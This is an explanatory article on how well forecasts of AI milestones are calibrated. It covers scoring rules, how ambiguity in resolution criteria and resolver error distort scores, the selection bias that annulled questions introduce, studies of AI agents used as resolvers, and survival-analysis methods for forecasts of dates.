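# Calibration of market and expert forecasts on AI milestones that are hard to judge

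## What calibration means and how AI milestone forecasts are settled

An AI milestone forecast gives a probability or a date for a future AI achievement, such as a score on a test, a gold medal at a mathematics contest, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loose term for a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Traders on prediction markets, users of forecasting websites and panels of experts all produce such forecasts, and governments and companies increasingly use them in planning.

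Trust in these forecasts should depend on how often they come true, which is hard to find out. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and collects thousands of such results over a career. A forecast of AGI by 2050 produces only one result, possibly decades later, and someone then has to judge whether AGI was achieved in time.

A carefully designed forecasting question comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it counts as a yes. The resolver applies these criteria and may be a person, a company, a panel, a vote or a computer program. The resolver's decision is called the resolution, and it may be a yes, a no, a number or a date. If the criteria are too ambiguous to apply, the resolver can annul the question, and then nobody receives a score on it.

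### Calibration, discrimination and scores

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Calibration is a property of a batch of forecasts, so no single outcome can show that "70%" was wrong, and even ten outcomes show little. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each will see exactly seven happen only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time.

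Calibration on its own is also cheap. Someone who knows that half the questions on a site come out yes can answer 50% to everything and be perfectly calibrated while telling nobody anything. What she lacks is discrimination, the habit of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. (Some statistics texts call this "resolution", which invites confusion with the settling of a question.) Suppose Ann and Bea forecast the same ten questions, five of which come true:

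| Forecaster | Probability given | Questions | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Bea | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Bea | 20% | 5 | 1 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Bea's forecasts would help someone make a decision. Their Brier scores reflect this difference. A Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions, so lower is better. Ann is off by 0.5 every time, so her score is 0.25. Bea is off by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

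The Brier score splits exactly into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the share of answers that are yes. Half the answers are yes, so the last term is 0.25 for both women, and both have a miscalibration penalty of zero. Bea's credit is 0.09, because the frequencies in her two groups (80% and 20%) each lie 0.3 from the overall 50%, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. A poor Brier score can therefore come from bad calibration, weak discrimination or a hard set of questions, and a reader can't tell which from the total alone.

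The other common measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. With natural logarithms, Ann averages −0.69 and Bea −0.50. The log score penalizes extreme errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If Bea had rounded her answers to 100% and 0%, her Brier score would be 0.20, still better than Ann's, but her log score would be minus infinity, because she would twice have given a probability of zero to what happened. For questions with a numerical answer, the forecaster gives a probability curve, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true value. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scores such questions on a scale where a flat curve over the allowed range gets zero, so any positive score is better than complete ignorance.

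Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that the guarantee holds when forecasters are paid their scores, which rarely happens outside experimental laboratories. Most real settings rank forecasters against one another. A forecaster who gains only from finishing first among several hundred may do better by reporting more extreme probabilities than she believes.

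### Who makes the forecasts

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance near 30%, allowing for fees and the cost of locking money up until the payout. The reward is profit, and traders with more money or more confidence move the price further. The exchange may resolve contracts itself or hand disputes to others, as Polymarket does with votes by holders of a token called UMA.

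On a forecasting platform, users enter probabilities instead of trading. The site pools these forecasts and scores them once the question resolves. Newspapers usually quote the pooled figure. Metaculus, the platform that appears most often in discussions of AGI dates, divides tournament prize pools according to each person's accuracy and how much forecasting they did. Good Judgment Open, which is also open to anyone, ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

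*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared a prediction market with polls of forecasters who worked in teams, using data from a large multi-year forecasting competition. The two methods were statistically tied. Who took part mattered more than the method, and small elite crowds beat larger ordinary ones.

The best-known elite forecasters are the superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe how to find such people: start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. This method identifies people who are good at questions that resolve within a year, but it cannot test whether they are also good at questions about 2050.

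Expert surveys choose people for their knowledge of AI. Most never score the answers, so respondents aren't rewarded for accuracy or penalised for carelessness. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly addresses this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public, including some questions that have answers within a few years. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters. The superforecasters came from an earlier US government tournament on geopolitics and from Good Judgment Inc, a company that certifies unusually accurate forecasters.

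### Milestones by the judgement they need

A forecast that AI will reach a given benchmark score takes the least judgement to settle, because whoever settles it can look up the score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts predicted what score language models would reach on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews this question among others.

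Someone still has to decide whose benchmark score counts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. They add that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report. If the resolution criteria mention only "the best score", the resolver has to choose which of these scores to use.

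The next kind of question depends on an award by an outside body. The XPT asked in which year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. The organisers set the problems and the standard for gold, so the resolver can rely on their standard. In July 2025 AI systems achieved what the Forecasting Research Institute calls "gold-level performance", and it counts the outcome as having happened. A stricter resolver might have asked whether performing at gold level is the same as winning a medal.

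More can go wrong when a question lists several tests, as Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" does by requiring one system to pass them all. Each test has its own conditions, any of the tests may fall out of use before a system attempts it, and the resolver must decide what counts as "one system". Some tests also depend on human judges. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, built on another Metaculus question when it defined the arrival of AGI as the moment when somebody develops a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. In such a test, the judges try hard to identify the machine. The result could depend on who the judges are and how long they have, and a system might be able to pass for years before anyone holds the test.

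A question about whether a company will announce that it has built AGI is easy to resolve, because the resolver only has to check whether the company made the announcement. The difficult judgement of whether AGI has been built is left to the company, which may have commercial reasons to announce it early or late. The XPT included a similar question about a person, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and domain experts 9%. These forecasts depend on what the forecasters expect of both AI and Bostrom, so nobody can infer their views on AI without knowing how cautious they think he is.

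Questions about a general state of the world, such as "AGI exists", take the most judgement to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a definition that is about as concrete as possible. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times what the human labour would. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. No one is going to measure all that across every occupation, so the question resolves according to what a majority of LEAP panelists agree on. Settling a question by what a group of people will say is called intersubjective resolution.

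The median expert gives 80% to the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. This forecast depends on whether the panel would recognise AGI as well as on whether AGI is built, so it is not the probability of AGI itself. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the system will exist, and 90% sure that a majority would then recognise it, should answer about 81%, plus the chance that the panel agrees when no such system exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem with a LEAP question on AI progress and suggests that many respondents probably misread it. The LEAP team corrected the wording in its document but held that the major findings were unaffected.

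*Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, compares the choice of resolution criteria with an old dispute in accounting between detailed rules and general principles. Detailed rules, like those in the MATH question, make it easy for two resolvers to agree, but a system can meet them without achieving what people cared about, or achieve it without meeting them. According to Sarma and colleagues, markets and platforms probably show earlier dates than surveys that use broader definitions, because platforms must narrow "reaching AGI" to something checkable and narrower targets are easier to hit. If they are right, part of the gap between a Metaculus date and a survey date comes from different definitions rather than different forecasting skill.

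### The calibration problem as RAND states it

Sarma and colleagues give three reasons it is hard to judge anyone's calibration on AGI: no AGI forecasts have resolved, skill on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones, and most AI experts are not forecasting experts. According to their report, large language models did the primary drafting, humans directed the work and checked the facts, and each coauthor reviewed every reference. Because language models drafted it, the report deserves more checking than usual.

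The conclusion about the first obstacle is sound. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, and AGI is a one-time event, so even its arrival would supply only one outcome. A thousand people forecasting the same event do not make a thousand independent tests. But "no resolved forecasts" is slightly too strong, because a forecast of AGI by 2020 resolved when 2020 ended. Forecasts with later dates remain censored, meaning that the event has not happened and we know only a lower limit on its date. Until people agree that AGI has arrived, the record can show that some forecasts were too early but not that any were too late.

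As evidence for this point, the RAND report quotes *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and concluded that those of experts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The quotation is accurate, but the comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) identified the mistake ten years before RAND repeated the claim. The public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala misread a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

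Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He argued that the wider case against expert timelines still holds because experts contradict one another, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise is hard to acquire in this field. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether AI researchers predict better than other people, a question the quoted sentence appears to settle.

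For the second obstacle, doubtful transfer, the RAND report relies on the XPT, where superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed about AI risk after months of discussion. That disagreement is weak evidence of doubtful transfer, because one side may be right. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a more direct check and found that participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Short-run skill may still transfer to long-run questions, but it cannot yet be used to choose between long-run views.

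The RAND report itself defines "high-level machine intelligence", the usual target in surveys of AI researchers, in two different ways. Its summary defines it as machines outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter defines it as machines carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A resolver could count the second definition as met for years before the first was.

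Sarma and colleagues say that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters, and cite a book from 2015. This still holds for AGI dates, but the XPT has since supplied some evidence on short-run questions. The two groups were nearly equally accurate overall, although the domain experts had put more probability on the fast AI progress that occurred. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review that the RAND report cites for the recent shift towards earlier dates, examined five groups of forecasters, each with its own weaknesses, and found none of their forecasts especially reliable.

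## How errors and discretion in judging outcomes change a score

A Brier score compares a forecast with the outcome that the resolver recorded. If the resolver makes a mistake or reads the question differently from the forecaster, the score is inaccurate, and nobody can tell from the score alone. The recorded outcome can be treated as a measurement with some error, like a medical test that misses some illnesses and gives some false alarms.

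### Errors in the recorded outcome

Take a batch of events that really happen at a rate q. Suppose the resolver misses a share m of the events that happen and records them as no. He also wrongly accepts a share f of the events that don't happen and records them as yes. The share of yes answers in the record is then

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 50 of them happen, as she expected. The resolver misjudges 4% of the events that happened and 4% of those that didn't. He correctly records 48 of the 50 as yes, but he also records 38 of the other 950 as yes. The total is 86, or 8.6%, so the forecaster seems to have badly underestimated the chances.

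Suppose she gives 70% to another 1,000 events and is right again, so 700 happen. This time the resolver never accepts a false yes, but marks a fifth of the real events as "no" on a technicality, perhaps because the source named in the criteria never published the figure. Only 560 events, or 56%, are recorded as having happened, so she looks overconfident by 14 points.

| | Events rightly given 5% | Events rightly given 70% |
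|---|---|---|
| Resolver's errors | 4% in each direction | misses 20% of real events |
| Share recorded as yes | 8.6% | 56% |
| Expected Brier score with a perfect resolver | 0.048 | 0.210 |
| Expected Brier score with this resolver | 0.080 | 0.266 |
| Best expected score for someone who knows the resolver's habits | 0.079 | 0.246 |

In the 5% case, errors in judging the outcome make the score about two-thirds worse. Even if the forecaster had known the error rates and answered 8.6%, she would have scored only slightly better, because most of the difference comes from random noise that affects any sensible forecaster about equally.

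The 70% case is more troubling because someone who answered 50% to every question without any thought would score 0.25 and beat her, even though her probabilities were exactly right. She could lower her score to 0.246 by learning which technicalities cause the resolver to make mistakes.

When errors are equally common in both directions, every recorded rate moves towards 50%, so a good forecaster looks overconfident at both ends of the scale. With a 4% error rate in each direction, events rightly given a 95% chance are recorded as happening 91.4% of the time. The relative distortion is largest for very low probabilities. Events rightly given a 1% chance are recorded as happening 4.9% of the time, nearly five times too often.

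Discrimination also shrinks, because the gap between the recorded rates of any two groups of forecasts is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f. Bea, whose 80% and 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated in the earlier example, would have recorded rates of 77.6% and 22.4%. Her credit for discrimination would fall from 0.09 to 0.076.

Anyone who knows m and f can undo the distortion by subtracting f from the recorded rate and dividing by 1 − m − f. But learning m and f requires checking a sample of resolutions by hand. The correction also assumes that the resolver's mistakes are independent of the forecasts. A resolver who consults the crowd's forecast when unsure will make the crowd look better calibrated than it is.

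### Forecasting the resolver

A proper score depends on the recorded outcome, so in the 70% case a rational forecaster who understands the resolver should answer 56%, even though she thinks the event has a 70% chance. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes this as a drawback of ambiguous questions, because forecasters have to predict the arbiter instead of the event when the arbiter's decision is hard to predict.

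Unambiguous questions can have the same problem. Gil gives the example of a Tradesports contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace. The launch took place, but the department would not confirm the details for national security reasons, so the exchange resolved the contract as no. A trader who knew a lot about North Korea lost money, but could have made money by knowing how the Pentagon deals with the press.

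Gil thinks the people who wanted a forecast of the launch got one, because traders seem to have assumed that confirmation would follow. If the traders had foreseen the problem, they would have been safe, but the price would have partly reflected their expectations about Pentagon press policy. *Systematizing Epistemics* gives a similar example, in which a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could become a forecast of how quickly health authorities would roll out tests.

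Platforms still have reason to resolve questions literally, because careful readers are then less likely to reach different reasonable interpretations. When they do, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus follows a question's written text whenever it can, and compares the criteria to a legal contract. But literal resolution makes m larger when something technical goes wrong. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful*, one commenter says it is "not uncommon" on Metaculus for a fairly clear answer to differ from the official resolution because of what most people would call a technicality. That is one user's impression, and the one-fifth in the example above is an illustration, not an estimate of how often this happens.

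Literal readings can also produce a false yes, an error that Parallel Forecast's *Best Practices* lists under "spurious resolutions".

According to the Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, anyone who proposes a resolution for a NASCAR race on Polymarket has to know that early results are still open to protests and penalties, even if the market's rules don't mention this. The 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess ended with two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's market on it allowed only one outcome to be true, so no available answer was correct, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025). *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) notes that ambiguous wording has also led to contested resolutions on the site.

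With enough money at stake, traders may try to change the outcome itself. Gil relays a story about a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The market used the change in his account's total over the week, so deleting tweets lowered the count. During a live stream, someone tipped Soulja Boy a couple of hundred dollars and offered more if he deleted tweets, which he did. Several traders reportedly made over $10,000 each.

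So a good score can reflect knowledge of the subject, skill at interpreting the resolution rules, or occasionally neither. An analyst could separate the first two by scoring the same forecasts against both the official resolutions and an independent judgement of what happened. A forecaster whose lead disappears under the independent judgement is good at predicting how resolvers will decide. That skill is profitable, but it is of little use to a government that wants to know when AI systems will be able to do a particular task.

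### Selection by annulment

Metaculus closes a question without an answer by resolving it as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or as "Annulled" when events have overturned one of the question's assumptions. Leaving these questions unscored is fair to the forecasters, but it changes the set of questions used to evaluate them.

Unclear outcomes often lie close to the line between yes and no, where forecasting is also hard. If 80 of 100 questions have clear outcomes and 20 are borderline, a calibrated forecaster might give 90% or 10% on the clear ones, for an average Brier score of 0.09, and 50% on the borderline ones, for 0.25. Her average over all 100 questions is 0.122. If the resolver annuls the borderline questions, her score improves to 0.09 even though her forecasting hasn't, because only the easy questions now count.

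Annulment can also make a calibrated forecaster look biased, and the direction depends on which outcomes tend to be unclear. Here are 100 events that a forecaster rightly gave a 30% chance each:

| What the resolver annuls | Yes answers left | No answers left | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| A tenth of the events and a tenth of the non-events | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| A third of the events that happened | 20 | 70 | 22% |
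| Two-sevenths of the events that didn't happen | 30 | 50 | 38% |

If a resolver annuls unclear successes and keeps the plain failures, forecasters seem to have expected too much of AI. A success can be unclear when, for example, AI systems reach the milestone a question was meant to describe, but one of the tests it listed no longer exists. Annulling unclear failures makes the same forecasters seem to have expected too little. This can happen when companies announce near misses as successes and nobody outside can check.

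It is hard to know which of these has happened, because an annulled question has no recorded outcome. An analyst can still set limits by counting all the annulled questions first as yes and then as no. Suppose a platform annuls 8 questions out of 100, and 30% of the other 92 come out yes. The share of yes outcomes among all 100 then lies between 27.6% and 35.6%. This range is tolerable for most purposes, but it widens quickly as annulments become more common.

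Many questions are rejected before anyone forecasts on them. According to Metaculus' *Question Writing*, the site normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. Researchers who generate questions by machine reject far more. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 745,000 questions and answers from news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, usually because the article didn't clearly settle the question.

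*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used an AI resolver with internet access to check each question, and discarded the question if the resolver could not settle it or disagreed with the article it came from. This removed 2,095 of 4,763 questions. The filter probably removed many wrong answers, but it also removed the questions on which the resolver and the article disagreed, which would have shown how much judgement matters.

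Scores for AI forecasts also leave out questions without a clear outcome. Prieto could score only the 69 of 111 questions in the Metaculus AI tournament that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the others were not due yet. Metaculus also annulled a separate question on which 185 people had forecast when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, so those forecasts don't count toward their track records.

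Gil describes how Augur, a prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain, shows forecasters the risk that a question will turn out to be invalid. It sells a contract that pays out if that happens. Forecasters can avoid questions where the contract's price is high, and traders have a reason to look for flaws early. The contract also gives people a reason to write bad questions on purpose, and Gil reports that scammers profited from doing so on an older version of Augur. A platform without money could ask a second question about whether the first will be annulled, but it might then need up to twice as many questions.

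### Measured error rates

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct checks of how large m and f are in practice, although the resolver was a set of AI agents and belonged to the researchers' own company, FutureSearch. The company's system wrote 1,499 questions due between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question. When the three disagreed, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

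An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 of the questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The expert's answers showed that the agents had made four errors: one yes that should have been a no, one no that should have been a yes, and two answers to questions they should have annulled. The expert would have annulled three questions in total, because the data that the criteria relied on were not available.

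From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). They estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). The estimates are slightly higher than the raw 4% and 3% because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. This in effect adds one error and one correct answer to the count (5 out of 102 is 4.9%).

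The 4.9% can't be used directly as m or f in the formula, because half of the errors were missed annulments. If the sample had the same share of yes answers as the full set, about 29%, then m would be roughly 3.5% and f roughly 1.5%, though each estimate rests on a single question. With these values, a true rate of 5% would be recorded as about 6%, which is much less distorted than the 8.6% in the earlier example.

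The Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. Opus 4.5 made all five annulments, and it saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If the expert's annulment rate holds for the whole set, about 60 questions should have been annulled.

Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road safety grants on its website within a given period. Gemini resolved it using the current page, because the page's "last updated" date fell inside the period. Depending on its instructions, Opus either determined that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates. A platform that swapped one model for the other would therefore change which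 questions count towards its scores, even if its rules stayed the same.

The agents' prompts also affected how they resolved questions. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on about 100. Gemini 3 Pro was also the study's most accurate forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Some of that lead could come from the forecaster and the resolver interpreting the criteria the same way, and 100 hand-checked questions are too few to rule this out.

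The paper compares its estimated annulment rate favourably with Metaculus's historical rate of about 8%, but the comparison is weak because 8% lies inside the interval around its own estimate. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions and judged 12 of them (also 8%) so ambiguous or flawed that they probably would not resolve successfully.

More importantly, these questions were unusually easy to settle. The system kept only about a tenth of its initial 14,073 questions, and each one had to have the top rating for both clarity and ease of automatic resolution. The topics included hurricanes, court cases and space launches, but none of the twelve groups was about AI.

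AI resolvers do much worse on questions that nobody has filtered for them. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three fairly small or inexpensive models 1,189 questions from the US exchange Kalshi, with up to ten web sources for each question. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched Kalshi's official resolution 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. Letting the models debate lowered agreement with Kalshi to about 76%, because models with right answers switched to wrong ones that other models defended confidently.

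Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, which implies about 71% accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was above 92% for sports and financial questions and below 67% for cryptocurrency and company news. The weaker models and limited sources probably explain much of the gap between Kota's results and the FutureSearch results, but the variation across topics suggests that a single error rate for "AI resolvers" means little.

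A platform also cannot estimate its errors by counting disputes, because a wrong resolution that nobody challenges is recorded as correct. Kota reports that people challenge only about 1.5% of the resolutions proposed through UMA, the system that Polymarket uses.

### Agreement between human resolvers

Both studies treated a human decision as the truth, but a second person might have decided differently. There seems to be no published study in which two people independently resolved the same set of forecasting questions. The closest evidence on how often they would agree comes from people who label test questions for language models.

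*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an outside validator choose the true answer from pairs of reference answers to 100 questions. The validator disagreed with the researchers on 7%. Some of these disagreements were probably slips, because the validator spent less than two minutes on each question. The researchers estimated that careful readers would disagree with them on 2% to 6%, and they warn that disagreements of this size could explain very small differences between models' scores. Disagreements about outcomes could likewise explain very small differences between forecasters' Brier scores.

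High agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), two people judged whether 400 questions were ambiguous and agreed on 98.3% of them. But both considered nearly all of the questions clear, so they would have agreed on about 97% even if each had assigned their "ambiguous" labels at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.453. According to the paper, kappa is unreliable for such lopsided data, and Gwet's AC1, which was 0.982, is a better measure.

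For AI milestones, the low kappa is the more useful warning. Two resolvers who check every month whether AGI has arrived will agree on "not yet" for years, so their agreement rate will look very high. But the important question is whether they would say yes in the same month, and those easy agreements provide almost no evidence about that.

### Why vague AI milestones may fare worse

The error rate for a question like "Has anyone built AGI?" is probably at least as high as the rate of about 5% for filtered, three-month questions. As Gil points out, the longer a question stays open, the more likely the world is to change in ways its author didn't foresee. Media outlets close, organisations change their methods, and researchers find errors in the benchmarks a question relies on.

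One of Gil's examples is a 2016 bet about whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what counted as a restaurant and what "regularly" meant, even though the terms had seemed clear. The arbiter was still unsure about the decision after making it. The term "weakly general AI" is at least as open to dispute as "restaurant".

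AI milestones also tend to arrive gradually, unlike a hurricane count, which passes fifteen on a particular day. An AI system may do a job badly, then adequately, then well over several years. Two reasonable resolvers with slightly different standards for "adequately" could disagree for much of that time.

Establishing that something has not happened is also difficult. Bosse and colleagues found this to be among the hardest tasks for their agents when news outlets would not have covered the event widely even if it had happened. If a company reached a milestone in its own laboratory and did not publish it, a resolver who searched the web would record a no.

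Finally, errors on AI questions are likely to come in clusters. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether a language model with a web browser and a calculator counts as a single AI system. The platform makes one decision on this point, and it applies to all ten. If that decision is odd, it produces ten errors in the same direction, and adding more questions of the same type won't average them out. Anyone who now grades AI researchers' answers to a 2016 survey has to make similar choices.

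One proposed remedy is a standing council of AI researchers to settle questions that no published fact can decide. The council could judge hypothetical cases. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. If nobody had tried to build one, a resolver who applied the wording literally would have to say no, even if the technology clearly existed. A council could say yes if it judged that a competent team would almost certainly have succeeded.

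Forecasters would then have to predict what the council will decide, much as LEAP's question on AGI requires them to predict what the panel will decide. The council's members would also change over the decades that some questions stay open. Choosing each question's judges at random would make it harder for forecasters to benefit from knowing the leanings of particular members. Members could also vote separately before they discuss a case, and the council could publish the split. That would finally provide data on how often human resolvers agree, and a researcher testing calibration could treat a 5–4 verdict as less certain than a 9–0 one.

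## Statistical checks for forecasts of dates

A question such as "Will an AI system do this by 2034?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve no only after it. While the question is open, its outcome is censored, so the questions that have already resolved are a misleading sample of all those asked.

### Why early results are all yes

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening within eight years, with the probability spread evenly over those years. After four years, 25 milestones have happened and 75 questions are still open. Someone who scores only the settled questions sees 25 forecasts of 50% that all resolved yes, and would wrongly conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated AI progress.

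This bias gives bad forecasters good scores. A colleague who gave 90% to everything would have a Brier score of 0.01 on the 25 settled questions, compared with her 0.25. Four years later, after another 25 questions had resolved yes and 50 had resolved no, his score would be 0.41 and hers would still be 0.25.

Scoring every question at one fixed date, including those still open, removes the bias. Her forecasts imply a 25% chance for each milestone by the end of year four, and 25 of the 100 have happened. Her Brier score at that date is 0.19. If the colleague also spread his 90% evenly, his forecasts imply 45% by year four and he scores 0.23.

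Fixed-date scoring needs more than a single number from the forecaster. If she said only "50% within eight years", the scorer has to guess how she would have spread that probability over the eight years. Spreading it evenly gives 25% by year four, while assuming a constant chance each year until the milestone is reached gives 29%. The scorer also has to choose the date before seeing the results, because choosing a date just after a run of successes would bring the bias back.

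### Questions that opened at different times

Platforms add questions all the time, so the questions in a set rarely all have the same starting date. Suppose 80 milestone questions have been open for four years and another 40 for only two. Ten milestones in the older group and five in the newer group happened in the first two years after their questions opened, and ten more in the older group happened in the next two. The raw share is 25 out of 120, or 21%. This is too low as an estimate of the share that happen within four years, because the newer questions have been open for only two.

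Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live, routinely deals with this problem. Its standard tool, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates of successive periods. In the first two years, 105 of 120 milestones remained unachieved (87.5%). In the next two, 60 of the 70 still under observation remained unachieved (85.7%). The product is 75%, so the estimate correctly puts the share achieved within four years at 25%.

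The Brier score needs a similar correction. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) describes it for medical predictions. Questions that remain under observation are given extra weight to represent similar ones that have dropped out. At the two-year mark, 105 milestones were unachieved but only 70 of them had a longer record, so each of those 70 counts 1.5 times. The weighted total is again 120, with 30 weighted yeses, and the calibrated forecaster's score returns to 0.19.

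Both corrections rely on newer questions resembling older ones. This is doubtful on AI platforms, because people often write a question when a milestone starts to look close. The analyst also cannot safely treat annulled questions as censored, since some may concern milestones that AI systems had nearly reached.

### Where the true date falls in the forecast

The probability integral transform uses the forecaster's whole probability curve, while fixed-date scoring uses only one point on it. When a milestone happens, the analyst looks up the probability the forecaster had given to it happening by that date. If the forecaster had given a 30% chance of it happening by March 2027 and it happened that month, the value is 0.30. The analyst repeats this for every milestone and looks at how the values are distributed.

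If a forecaster is calibrated, the probabilities she gave to each event happening by the date it actually happened should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. One event in ten should happen before the date by which she gave it a 10% chance, half should happen before her median date, and so on. Haider and colleagues illustrate this with four cancer patients, each with a different predicted survival curve. The patients died when their own curves gave them an 85%, 60%, 30% and 13% chance of still being alive, so there was one death in each quarter of the probability range, as there should be if the curves are calibrated.

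Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) explain in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that the shape of the histogram shows what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. For dates, a pile of values near 0 means events came earlier than she expected. Piles at both ends mean her ranges were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide. If a survey records only the dates by which each person gives an event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, the exact value is unknown, but the four intervals those dates create should still contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the outcomes.

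The same method works for quantities, and Prieto used it on the Metaculus AI tournament. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of publications. These errors cancelled out over all 69 settled questions, so the values were consistent with an even spread and the crowd seemed unbiased. Prieto also found that when the crowd was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, four times as many outcomes should fall in the second range as in the first.

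An even spread is also easy to achieve without knowing much. Haider and colleagues tested a model that gave every patient in a dataset the same survival curve, and it passed the test for an even spread on all eight datasets with the highest possible p-value. A forecaster could pass in the same way by giving every AI milestone the historical distribution of waiting times, but nobody knows that distribution.

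### Including milestones that have not happened

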